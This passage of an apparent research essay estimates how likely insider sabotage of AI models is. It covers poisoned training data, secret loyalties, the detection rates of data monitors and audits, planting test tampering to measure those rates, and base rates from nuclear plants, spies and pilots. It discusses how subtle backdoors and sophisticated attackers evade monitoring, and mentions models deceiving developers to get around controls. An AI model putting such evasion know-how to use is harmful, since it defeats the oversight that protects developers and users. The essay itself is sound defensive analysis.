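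Training data may help even more. Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that small amounts of poisoned data can be enough to alter a model, so a useful monitor has to pick out rare examples. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random examples from each of several datasets on a five-point scale of concern. The table shows three of the datasets. Its last column is a rough estimate that compares the number of poisoned examples given the top rating with the number expected in a sample of 100.

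| Poisoned share of the dataset | Examples with the top rating | Of these, poisoned | Rough share of poisoned examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 32% |

The black-box audits had almost entirely missed the same loyalties. Finding a third of the poisoned examples would be more than enough if a person then investigated them, because one confirmed example can expose the whole attempt. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend monitoring the data as a primary defence.

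Finding the poisoned examples would be harder in a bigger dataset with a smaller share of them. In each of the three samples, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless examples, or about 2%. If a company had a million examples, 300 of them poisoned, and the monitor performed equally well, it would flag about 100 poisoned examples and 20,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 200 flagged examples to find each poisoned one. That is feasible for a company that takes the threat seriously, but a tired reviewer could easily miss the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such monitoring altogether.

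Companies also have a disadvantage, because their staff usually have no particular reason to suspect sabotage. The auditors in these experiments knew that somebody might have planted something, and AuditBench's auditor was looking for a planted behaviour in every model. ByteDance's engineers, by contrast, were looking for a bug. The experiments also measure only what happens once an audit begins, so they overstate d for a company that audits only some of its models.

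The net effect of these differences depends on the kind of sabotage. For a model that misbehaves openly, a careful company's d could be close to 1, since Anthropic's researcher needed only two hours. For a narrow secret loyalty, it seems safer to assume a d close to zero unless the company also checks its training data. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs can leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

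### How a company could measure its own detection probability

A company could run its own experiments using error seeding, a software testing technique in which engineers add known faults to a program and count how many the testers find. It would plant tampering in its models and training data, much as companies already test their networks by hiring people to break into them.

A small group, separate from the reviewers and auditors, would make harmless changes to test copies of the company's models, code and data. It would keep a sealed list of these changes and let the normal reviews and audits run without warning the people doing them. When the exercise ended, the group would count the changes the checks caught and remove the rest. It should also record how long each discovery took and how many untouched items the reviewers and auditors flagged.

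The arithmetic is the rule of three turned round. If the checks catch each change independently with probability d, the chance that they catch all n is d^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% lower bound on d:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

If auditors find all 20 changes, this gives 0.86. The shortcut gives nearly the same answer, since it puts the share missed at about 3/20, or 15%, at most. If the company in the illustration had measured this d for its security team, at least 4,300 of its 5,000 person-years would count towards the team's estimate.

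A few misses lower the bound considerably, as the next table shows for 20 planted changes.

| Changes found | Best estimate of d | 95% lower bound on d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

To support a detection probability (d) of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, the checks would have to catch all 59 of 59 planted changes. The changes would also have to differ substantially, because twenty versions of the same trick are closer to one trial than to twenty.

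Even a perfect detection rate applies only to tampering similar to what was planted. Suppose testers plant ten crude changes and ten subtle ones, and the checks catch all of the crude ones but only three of the subtle ones. The overall detection rate is 65%, but an insider who knows how the checks work will choose a subtle change, and the estimated rate for those is 30%. The company should therefore report each kind separately and pay most attention to the lowest rate. It should also ask people who know its defences well to design the changes, because insiders with that knowledge are the ones it most needs to catch.

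The exercise could itself weaken security, because staff who know about it may assume that a real backdoor is another test, and an insider who is caught could claim to have been taking part. Two people from different teams should hold copies of the sealed list of planted tampering, so that someone can check every discovery against it immediately.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Error seeding can also estimate how many real faults remain. If testers find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, which suggests that there were about 50 and that ten remain. This works only if the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. It also fails when testers have found no real faults, because the estimate is then zero whatever the detection rate, d. A company with no known sabotage can therefore use seeding to estimate d, but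 not to estimate how much sabotage it has missed.

Capture-recapture doesn't require planting anything. Biologists use it to count wild animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For software, two teams search for faults independently, and the faults both teams find correspond to the marked animals caught again.

Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in a set of training data and the second finds ten, six of which the first team also found. The first team caught six of the second team's ten, so its d is about 0.6, and the data probably contains about 20 faults in total (12 divided by 0.6). Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four that neither team found.

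An AI company could measure how often its reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, such as mislabelled examples and accidental bugs, which are common enough to count. The catch rate would show how thoroughly they read data and code, but it would probably overstate their chance of catching sabotage, because nobody tries to hide an ordinary mistake.

The method also assumes that a fault one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If there were ten more faults that neither team's tools could detect, the overlap would be the same, but the true total would be 30 and the first team's d would be 0.4. Using different tools reduces this problem. In TrojAI, a combination of several teams' detectors beat the best single detector in ten of the first eleven rounds, which suggests that the teams had different blind spots. A carefully planted backdoor could still evade every team's detector.

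## How often insiders sabotage other kinds of organisation

Planting tampering can measure how often auditors find sabotage, but not how often insiders attempt it. The AI companies' record is too short to provide that estimate, so it has to come from other organisations. Statisticians call the frequency of an event in a comparable population its base rate, and the population the reference class. Nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, airlines and corporate IT departments have all trusted many people with the means to do serious damage, and in each a few have abused that trust.

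To calculate a rate from those cases, we need the number of acts and the person-years of access over which they occurred. Lists of insider cases usually include only the acts, so some of the person-year figures below are rough. But the rates differ so widely that an error of a factor of two or three rarely matters.

### Damage at nuclear power plants

Nuclear plants have the most useful record, because insiders there have committed sabotage and a regulator has tried to count it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that identified 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 operating reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

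A fair rate of sabotage has to include the plants where nothing happened. Those 24 sites are on the list because something happened there, so a rate based on them alone would be too high. It would be 32 acts in 168 site-years (24 sites over seven years), or about one act every five years at each site.

The number of reactors that had been in commercial operation for at least a year doubled from 34 in 1974 to 68 in 1980, according to Brooks's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983*. The yearly counts over those seven years add up to 387 reactor-years, so the 32 acts amount to one every 12 reactor-years, less than half the rate at the affected sites alone.

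A comparison with AI companies needs a rate per person. Brooks also gives the number of workers at these reactors who received a measurable radiation dose in each year, which is a rough guide to how many people could reach important equipment. The annual totals add up to about 312,000 person-years, so the rate is about 1 act per 10,000 person-years.

The choice of denominator could easily change this rate by a factor of two. Brooks (1981) reported in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1979* that plants monitored 109,160 people in 1979, but only 64,073 received a measurable dose. Counting everyone monitored would lower the rate to about 0.6 per 10,000, if the proportion was similar in other years. Both totals exclude construction workers, although the 32 acts include some at construction sites, and adding these workers would lower the rate further. But a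 contractor who came for a few weeks of repairs counts as a full worker-year, which makes the rate look lower than it was.

The number of acts is also uncertain, because the NRC often could not tell whether anyone had meant to do damage. NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-27* (1983) describes a plant where an operator found a valve shut that should have been open, leaving part of the emergency cooling system unable to work. The valve had been open the previous afternoon, and the chain and padlock that held it in place were gone. Nobody proved a motive. The 32 acts may therefore include some mistakes, and may leave out sabotage at other plants that looked like a mistake.

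### Minor acts and serious ones

*Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* (1983), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a narrower count. It lists 11 events from 1980 to 1982 that may have been deliberate acts against equipment in "vital areas", the locked parts of a plant where a failure could endanger the public. Plant employees apparently committed all of them. They cut cables to safety equipment, closed valves to an emergency system while the plant was running, and tampered with a backup generator. Brooks's figures for those years total about 247,000 worker-years, so the rate is about 0.45 per 10,000 worker-years.

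The NRC considered only one of the 11 events serious enough to report to Congress, which makes the rate of serious acts about 0.04 per 10,000. It had no record of any successful radiological sabotage, meaning a deliberate act that could release enough radiation to endanger the public. The nuclear industry's count of such sabotage was therefore also zero, and over the roughly 479,000 worker-years from 1974 to 1982, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06 per 10,000 on its rate.

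So the same workforce committed dozens of minor acts of sabotage but caused no catastrophe. The known cases at AI companies follow a similar pattern. In both industries, the number of cases depends on how serious an act must be to count.

The counts also depend on how events are labelled. The NRC's list of security events shows 16 cases of vandalism at nuclear plants from 1976 to 1980, half the number in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite. The study's count starts two years earlier, but the gap may have more to do with what each source counted as deliberate damage. A later edition of the NRC list, *Safeguards Summary Event List* (1992), shows 109 cases of tampering or vandalism from 1976 to 1989. It has a separate category, "nonradiological sabotage", for events that the FBI described as sabotage, so identical acts could be counted in different categories.

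### Why famous cases make a poor numerator

Two other nuclear cases often appear in discussions of insiders. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating. In 2012 staff at the San Onofre plant in California found engine coolant in the oil system of a backup generator. The generator would have failed if the plant had needed it, and an internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering.

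The third case did the most damage to a working plant. In 2014 someone at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor opened a locked valve and drained the lubricant from the turbine, which overheated. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn 2017) reports that the sabotage shut the plant for months and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. By late 2016 nobody had worked out who did it or why.

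These cases show that serious sabotage is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. The world had about 400 working reactors on average between 1982 and 2014, or some 13,000 reactor-years. Three acts of sabotage in that time would be one every 4,300 reactor-years, a rate hundreds of times lower than the American rate for the 1970s. Almost all of that difference probably arises because people tend to remember and publish serious cases, and not minor ones such as somebody shutting a valve for a few hours.

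*Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* (Camp and Williams) notes that few cases of nuclear theft or sabotage are public, and that operators may hesitate to disclose incidents for fear of embarrassment. AI companies have the same reason to keep quiet, so a list of the AI incidents that made the news may be as incomplete as the list of famous nuclear ones.

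### Spies with security clearances

Spying resembles the kind of sabotage that worries AI companies most. A spy betrays an employer, often for another country, and tries to keep doing so without being noticed. An engineer who gave an AI model a hidden loyalty to a foreign government would be doing much the same thing.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the US defence research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who committed spying or related offences. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later. A rate per clearance holder should count only the 37 of them who held a security clearance when they began, which excludes 29 who had none and one whose status is unknown. Many people without clearances relied on an accomplice who had one.

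Several million people hold US government clearances at a time, and about 4.2 million did in 2015. If the average was 3 million over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, the total is 78 million person-years, and the rate is about 0.5 new spies per million person-years. An average of 2 million would give a rate of 0.7, and an average of 5 million would give 0.3. Including spies who had no clearance would raise the rate by about 80%, which is a bigger error than most plausible mistakes in the number of clearance holders would cause.

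Herbig is certain that there are other cases, some unpublished and some undiscovered, and a few known spies went unnoticed for decades. But investigators would have to have missed a very large number of cases for the rate to be high. For one clearance holder in 1,000 to start spying each year, there would have to be about 2,100 spies for every one in Herbig's data. If investigators found one spy in ten, the true rate would still be only about 5 per million clearance holders a year.

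A better reason to adjust the rate is that many clearance holders never see anything a foreign government would pay for. If only one in ten does, and all the spies come from that group, the group's rate is ten times the rate for all clearance holders. Counting every employee of an AI company lowers its rate in the same way. With both adjustments, the spying rate would reach about 50 per million, or 0.5 per 10,000. That is close to the rate for vital equipment at nuclear plants, but it depends on two invented factors of ten.

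### Pilots who crash their own aircraft

Missed cases are hardly a problem for airliners, because people will almost certainly notice if a pilot crashes one. Investigators may still disagree about the cause.

Official investigations concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, a LAM Mozambique flight in 2013 and a Germanwings flight in 2015. US investigators also blamed pilots for the crashes of a SilkAir flight in 1997 and an EgyptAir flight in 1999, but Indonesian and Egyptian authorities did not accept those findings. The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014 remains unexplained. That makes between three and six deliberate airline crashes from 1990 to 2019, depending on how many of the disputed or unexplained cases are counted.

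If there were about 200,000 airline pilots on average over those 30 years, which is only a rough guess, they worked 6 million pilot-years, and the rate is between 0.5 and 1 deliberate crashes per million pilot-years. Airlines also made roughly 700 million flights, so a deliberate crash happened about once in every 120 to 230 million flights. The rate per flight sounds far more reassuring only because each pilot flies hundreds of times a year. An AI engineer who can change training data also has hundreds of chances a year to do so, and a rate per working day would make sabotage at an AI lab look just as rare.

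The pilots' rate is the most reliable of these figures, but it may be the least relevant to AI. A pilot who crashes an airliner on purpose nearly always intends to die, and very few people who hold a grudge or take foreign money would be willing to do that. The rate does show how rare an extreme act can be among screened professionals, even when each of them could commit it on any working day.

### Why IT sabotage has no usable rate

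Corporate computer systems are closer to what an AI engineer works with every day, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme have studied sabotage of them in detail. Bunn cites a study by three of these researchers, Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak, in which 92% of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. In well over half the cases, people in the organisation already thought the saboteur was disgruntled.

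This helps in deciding whom to worry about, but it doesn't show how often sabotage happens. The researchers started from known attacks and looked back at what had led to them, rather than following a fixed group of employees to see how many attacked. Suppose that 10% of a company's staff have such a bad experience each year, and that 92% of the sabotage comes from those people. They are then about 100 times as likely as their colleagues to commit sabotage, whether the company has one act of it a year or one a century.

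Collections of this sort can also include attacks by people who have lost their jobs and are no longer insiders, but whose passwords still work. A company can prevent these attacks by closing accounts promptly, but that doesn't prevent sabotage by an engineer who still works there.

Surveys by security vendors ask organisations whether they have had an "insider incident", a phrase that often covers carelessness and theft as well as sabotage. Insiders can do real damage by accident. Bunn did so in 1994, when he put a floppy disk into a computer at a Russian hotel and caused what was then considered the second-worst virus infestation in the State Department's history.

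These surveys also tend to count affected organisations rather than incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of companies report at least one insider incident a year. If incidents are independent, this implies an average of 0.92 incidents per company. That is about 0.9 incidents per 10,000 person-years if each company has 10,000 employees, but about 92 if each has 100. Calculating a sabotage rate requires both the companies' headcounts and the number of incidents that were deliberate tampering.

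Using the wrong total would make the nuclear figures just as misleading. The NRC recorded 510 security events at power plants from 1976 to mid-1982, according to GAO. Of these, 346 related to bomb threats, and only three of those involved an actual device. Only 31 of the 510 events were vandalism, so counting them all would have inflated the rate of vandalism by a factor of 16.

### What each rate predicts for 5,000 person-years

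The table applies these rates to the example of 1,000 people with access for five years. The last row uses a hypothetical rate of one act per 1,000 person-years for comparison. The figures for spies and pilots use the rough denominators above, and the last column assumes that acts are independent.

| Reference class | Known acts | Person-years | Rate per 10,000 person-years | Acts predicted in 5,000 person-years | Chance of none |
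|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, possibly deliberate damage, 1974–80 | 32 | 312,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| US nuclear plants, acts against vital equipment, 1980–82 | 11 | 247,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 80% |
| US nuclear plants, acts reported to Congress, 1980–82 | 1 | 247,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 98% |
| US nuclear plants, radiological sabotage, 1974–82 | 0 | 479,000 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.03 | at least 97% |
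| Clearance holders who began spying, 1990–2015 | 37 | 78 million | 0.005 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| Airline pilots, deliberate crashes, 1990–2019 | 3 to 6 | 6 million | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.005 | over 99% |
| Corporate IT sabotage | No full count | Unknown | No usable rate | – | – |
| Hypothetical: one per 1,000 | – | – | 10 | 5 | 0.7% |

If AI insiders commit sabotage about as rarely as pilots deliberately crash airliners, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly go five years without an act of sabotage. Observing none therefore adds almost nothing to the case that the risk is low. It is strong evidence only against much higher rates, such as one act per 1,000 insiders a year, and only if sabotage is nearly always discovered.

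The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many acts of sabotage become known. If all of them do, a clean record is about 150 times as likely at a rate of one act per million person-years as at one per thousand. If only one in ten does, it is just 1.6 times as likely, so a clean record would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

The rates in the table count only discovered cases, so they can predict the number of known cases at AI companies only if those companies are about as good at discovering sabotage as the organisations in the table. Checking a model for a secret loyalty is harder than checking whether a valve in a nuclear plant is open or shut, so the nuclear rates probably predict more known cases of covert tampering than AI companies would have at the same true rate.

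At the nuclear plants' highest rate, a group of this size would go five years without known sabotage 60% of the time. The illustrative record would therefore not show that AI insiders were any more trustworthy than American nuclear workers in the 1970s. Someone who initially thought the nuclear rate and the spying rate equally likely to apply would still give the nuclear rate a probability of about 38% after seeing this record.

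The AI industry has three known cases of crude tampering, at ByteDance and xAI. At the nuclear plants' rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years, three cases would be expected in about 29,000 person-years of relevant access. Banerjee's highest estimate is that 2,000 people have such access at the leading companies, and they would take more than 14 years to accumulate 29,000 person-years. His estimate may leave out some of the companies where the tampering happened, and three cases are too few for a precise rate. But the comparison gives no sign that crude tampering is less common at AI companies than it was at nuclear plants, and it may well be more common.

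### Which organisations resemble an AI company

The choice of reference class changes the predicted number of acts of sabotage by a factor of about 200, far more than any of the uncertainties in the denominators. No class matches AI companies in every respect, so it helps to compare the classes on the likely causes of sabotage.

Careful screening should lower the rate of sabotage. Clearance holders go through government investigations, and airline pilots have regular medical checks. American nuclear plants in the early 1980s had much weaker screening, because the NRC required it only for guards. AI companies probably fall in between, since a private employer can check references and criminal records but cannot investigate people the way a government can.

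Screening also misses people who change after they are hired. Ilyass Boughalab passed the checks for access to Doel 4's vital areas and later left to fight for the Islamic State. His family says he became radicalised after he was cleared. He had nothing to do with the turbine sabotage, but he could have reached far more dangerous equipment.

Bunn and Sagan warn that organisations which see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to assume that insider threats exist only elsewhere. Managers of AI companies may be tempted to assume the same, and so to choose spies or pilots as the reference class because the rates for those groups are comfortingly low.

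Grievances seem to matter most for crude sabotage. The NRC believed that the people behind the 11 acts were disgruntled or retaliating during labour disputes, and four of the acts took place during one such dispute at a single plant in 1982. Tian Keyu's complaint about how ByteDance shared out computing power fits this pattern. AI engineers earn far more than most plant workers, but high pay does not prevent arguments over resources, credit or promotion.

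*Nuclear plant security*, a trade article, describes the typical potential saboteur as a disgruntled or vengeful employee with less than two years' service who acts on impulse. If AI saboteurs are similar, AI companies' many recent hires are already in the period when they are most likely to commit sabotage, so the absence of observed sabotage by them is better evidence than it would be if resentment took years to build. The profile fits an intern who attacks a colleague's training runs better than it fits a recruited agent. The study behind the profile also cautioned against trusting long-serving staff too readily.

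Some insiders act for a cause. The Texas Observer (1981) reported that two trainee operators at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia poured a caustic substance on fuel rods, and a month later held a press conference to say they had done it to draw attention to safety problems. The NRC rejected most of their claims, and a court convicted them. An AI researcher who thought a model too dangerous to release might damage it for similar reasons, although none of the known cases had this motive. Such a person might well want publicity, so the lack of public claims is fairly good evidence that this has not happened often.

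The personal consequences of acting differ greatly between the classes. The pilot dies, and several of Herbig's spies received life sentences. Tian faces a court award, but his career has continued. If penalties deter people at all, this is a reason to expect a higher rate at AI companies than among pilots or spies.

Foreign governments, however, are likely to be far more interested in a leading AI model than in a feedwater pump. Of the recent spies Herbig studied, 40% were recruited and the rest volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited most of the 40%, and friends or family recruited the others. Money was the most common motive, followed by divided loyalties. These motives fit an engineer who plants a backdoor better than the labour disputes do, so espionage is the better guide to covert sabotage on behalf of a state.

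Crude sabotage is easy in both industries. A plant worker can shut a valve in seconds, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt almost as quickly. Planting a backdoor takes more skill and planning, particularly if it has to survive the company's tests. Fewer people could do it, and an impulsive person would be less likely to finish.

Rank is a poor guide to who could do the most harm. Camp and Williams give the example of Elyesa Bazna, a British ambassador's valet who passed thousands of classified documents to Nazi intelligence during the Second World War. Rank is a poor guide at AI companies too, because junior staff handle the training data directly.

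No single rate therefore suits all AI sabotage. For crude tampering, the nuclear plants' rate of 0.5 to 1 act per 10,000 person-years seems a sensible starting point, though it may be low given the cases at ByteDance and xAI. It is close to the middle one of the three priors used earlier. For a backdoor or secret loyalty, a better range is from 0.005 acts per 10,000 person-years, the rate for spying, to 0.04, the rate for serious nuclear acts. The true rate could be higher, because neither figure includes undiscovered cases and many clearance holders have little worth stealing. At those rates, the illustrative group would produce between 0.002 and 0.02 acts in five years, so it would almost certainly have a clean record even if its company had no defences against covert sabotage.

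## How long insiders stay hidden and which cases become public

The rates of sabotage and spying in other fields count only insiders who were caught. The reliability of these rates depends on how long insiders usually stay hidden and how many never come to light. Spying has the best records, because American researchers have noted how long each known spy operated.

### How long spies last

Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, analysed 148 Americans convicted of espionage between 1945 and 1998, about half of them military and half civilian.

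| Length of espionage | Military | Civilian | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first attempt | 27 (37%) | 12 (16%) | 39 (26%) |
| Less than a year | 14 (19%) | 16 (21%) | 30 (20%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 18 (25%) | 28 (37%) | 46 (31%) |
| 5 years or more | 14 (19%) | 19 (25%) | 33 (22%) |

Nearly half of these spies lasted less than a year, which Fischer considers good news. But many of those caught early were volunteers, who had to find a buyer. Almost 40% of volunteers failed at the first attempt, compared with 7% of recruited spies. The FBI watches the embassies that volunteers tend to approach, and Herbig describes several would-be sellers who unknowingly negotiated with undercover agents. An engineer who plants a backdoor for personal reasons doesn't need to contact anyone, and one recruited by a foreign state already has a buyer.

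The table also understates how long spies stay hidden, because it leaves out everyone who was never caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all spies are clumsy and get caught within a year, while the careful half have a 5% chance of getting caught each year. After ten years, investigators would have caught all the clumsy spies and 40% of the careful ones. About 75% of the spies they caught would have lasted less than a year, compared with about 53% of all spies. The 30% of all spies not yet caught would still be at work and missing from the table.

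Long spying careers became rarer among the 209 offenders in Herbig's larger set. Of those who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and 18% for those who began between 1990 and 2015. Herbig finds this heartening, but some of the fall would have appeared even if spies had become no easier to catch. By 2015, nobody who began in 2012 could have spied for five years, while spies who began in the 1970s had had decades to be discovered. Rapid hiring similarly makes the known cases at AI companies look short, because many employees joined recently.

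A spy can also stop spying long before being discovered. FBI agent Earl Pitts sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1996, after a Russian diplomat had defected and exposed him. For a backdoor, the time until discovery matters more than the length of the insider's career, because the backdoor can outlast that career.

### Discoveries that came late or by luck

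Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly against Soviet spies, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. He was not especially careful. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he put Soviet cash into an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could log such searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after an allegation.

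People around Hanssen noticed something was wrong. After he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector, colleagues informally tried to limit what he could see, but nobody recorded the breach. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, but the supervisor dismissed the concern.

In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested its two most important informants in the KGB, and it formed a task force to find out who had betrayed them. The FBI's document controls were so poor that the task force could not establish who had had access to the two cases, so it investigated no employees. In September 1987 it nevertheless reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Hanssen had betrayed both men two years earlier. An AI company that can't reconstruct who changed a training dataset could similarly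 report that it had no evidence of sabotage.

In the 1990s the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for spying done by Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. It identified Hanssen in late 2000, after obtaining original Russian records of his spying. A saboteur who works for a foreign state may leave similar records there, but one who works alone leaves none.

Luck played a larger part in the second case. xz Utils is a free compression tool used in many versions of Linux. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project harmless improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). That access made whoever was using the name an insider.

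On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it 34 days later, after noticing that remote logins were using too much computing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his test, a login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Jia Tan had already given a false explanation for the memory errors and released a new version to get rid of them. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, stressed that he was not a security researcher.

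The 34 days do not include the more than two years Jia Tan worked on the project before planting the backdoor. Anyone who had judged Jia Tan on past conduct would have seen only useful work. The discovery also depended on a flaw that made the attacker's code run slowly. A backdoor in a model's weights would not cause such a slowdown, because a model does the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever values its weights have.

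The third saboteur's own code exposed him. Davis Lu, a developer at a company in Ohio, lost some of his responsibilities in a 2018 reorganisation and then planted code that crashed servers. He also planted a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (the company's list of accounts), according to *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio).

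Lu's kill switch activated on September 9, 2019, when the company put him on leave, and it affected thousands of users. By then, the code that crashed servers had been in place for at least five weeks. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* describes a similar attack at a defence manufacturer, where an angry administrator's hidden code deleted software after the company dismissed him.

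Revenge of this kind usually has to be noticed to succeed. If Lu's employer had never disabled his account, the kill switch might have stayed in its systems for years. Someone who plants a secret loyalty wants it to stay hidden indefinitely, so vengeful saboteurs probably make up a larger share of known saboteurs than of all saboteurs.

### Warning signs before IT sabotage

Saboteurs like Lu often worry the people around them before they act. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) compared 30 cases in detail. In 97% of them, the saboteur had already caused concern among supervisors or colleagues, for example by fighting with co-workers or missing work. In 87%, the saboteur had also made technical preparations that the organisation failed to detect, such as setting up a secret account.

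Although 97% of the saboteurs had worried somebody, most employees who worry somebody will not commit sabotage. The warning signs included poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code, which are far more common than sabotage. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 insiders in the illustration cause concern each year, and that the sabotage rate is 1 act per 10,000 person-years. Managers would then hear about 1,000 employees who caused concern for every act of sabotage. They could not treat all these employees as suspects, but they could check each one's accounts and recent code changes, which might reveal the preparations that these organisations missed.

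Moore and colleagues caution that their findings can't be confidently generalised. They chose well-documented cases, and people who have just experienced an attack are likely to remember odd behaviour they would otherwise have forgotten. The pattern also fits angry employees better than patient infiltrators. Jia Tan was a diligent and helpful contributor. Hanssen repeatedly broke security rules, but the FBI did almost nothing about it.

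### What anonymous surveys reveal

Science is one of the few fields where we can compare how common fraud is with how often it is discovered, because researchers have anonymously surveyed scientists about whether they have faked data. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven such surveys, in which about 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The US government had confirmed fraud by only about 1 in 100,000 scientists by one count, or 1 in 10,000 by another. Dividing these rates by 2% gives a detection probability between 0.0005 and 0.005.

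That is probably too low, because the surveys included minor changes to data that no official would investigate, and some covered a scientist's whole career. But even if these differences accounted for nine-tenths of the gap, d would still be at most 0.05.

Routine checks found far more misconduct than the official counts. Fanelli cites audits from 1977 to 1990 in which the US Food and Drug Administration judged 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. A journal that checked 800 submitted papers found improperly altered images in eight. These checks covered different groups of scientists, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the misconduct could have been found if anyone had looked.

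Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands for a newer study, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). Their figures were higher. They estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it in the previous three years.

They used randomised response, a technique that hides what any one person has done. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and tells the truth on any other number. If a share p of the group is guilty, the share who answer "yes" is 1/6 + (2/3)p. Researchers can solve for p without learning who is guilty. For example, if 19.5% answer "yes", p is about 4.3%.

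The technique does not help if guilty people don't respond to the survey, and only about 21% of researchers responded at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a rate. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, a review and survey of dubious research practices, notes that such estimates are contested, partly because people tend to give answers that make them look good.

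A similar survey could not measure sabotage at AI companies, because sabotage is probably much rarer than faked data. Suppose one of 2,000 insiders has committed sabotage and 0.5% of the others tick the wrong box. The survey would produce about ten false confessions and at most one real one. Companies could learn more by asking about common events, such as how often staff see unreviewed changes go into a training run and whether they report them.

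### Cases that companies keep to themselves

Even when a company catches a saboteur, the public may never hear about it. CERT helped run surveys of American organisations in the early 2010s, in which victims said they handled roughly three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without police or legal action. Many of those incidents were probably minor, so the share may be lower for serious sabotage. But companies also have reasons to keep serious cases quiet, since a trial can reveal how the attack worked and alarm customers. Prosecutors did not name Lu's employer when they announced his conviction and sentence.

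A company may also be tempted to dismiss an employee quietly when it can't prove intent. Public cases therefore tend to involve visible damage or strong evidence against one person. A case about a suspicious batch of training examples that several people could have added is much less likely to reach court.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the law seldom forces an AI company to disclose sabotage. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. One of those three, unauthorised modification of a model's weights, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

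The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty might qualify. A company that found an ordinary backdoor and removed it before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report it.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours, under a law due to take effect in January 2027. The reports go to state officials and, as Arnold and Llerena note, need to contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

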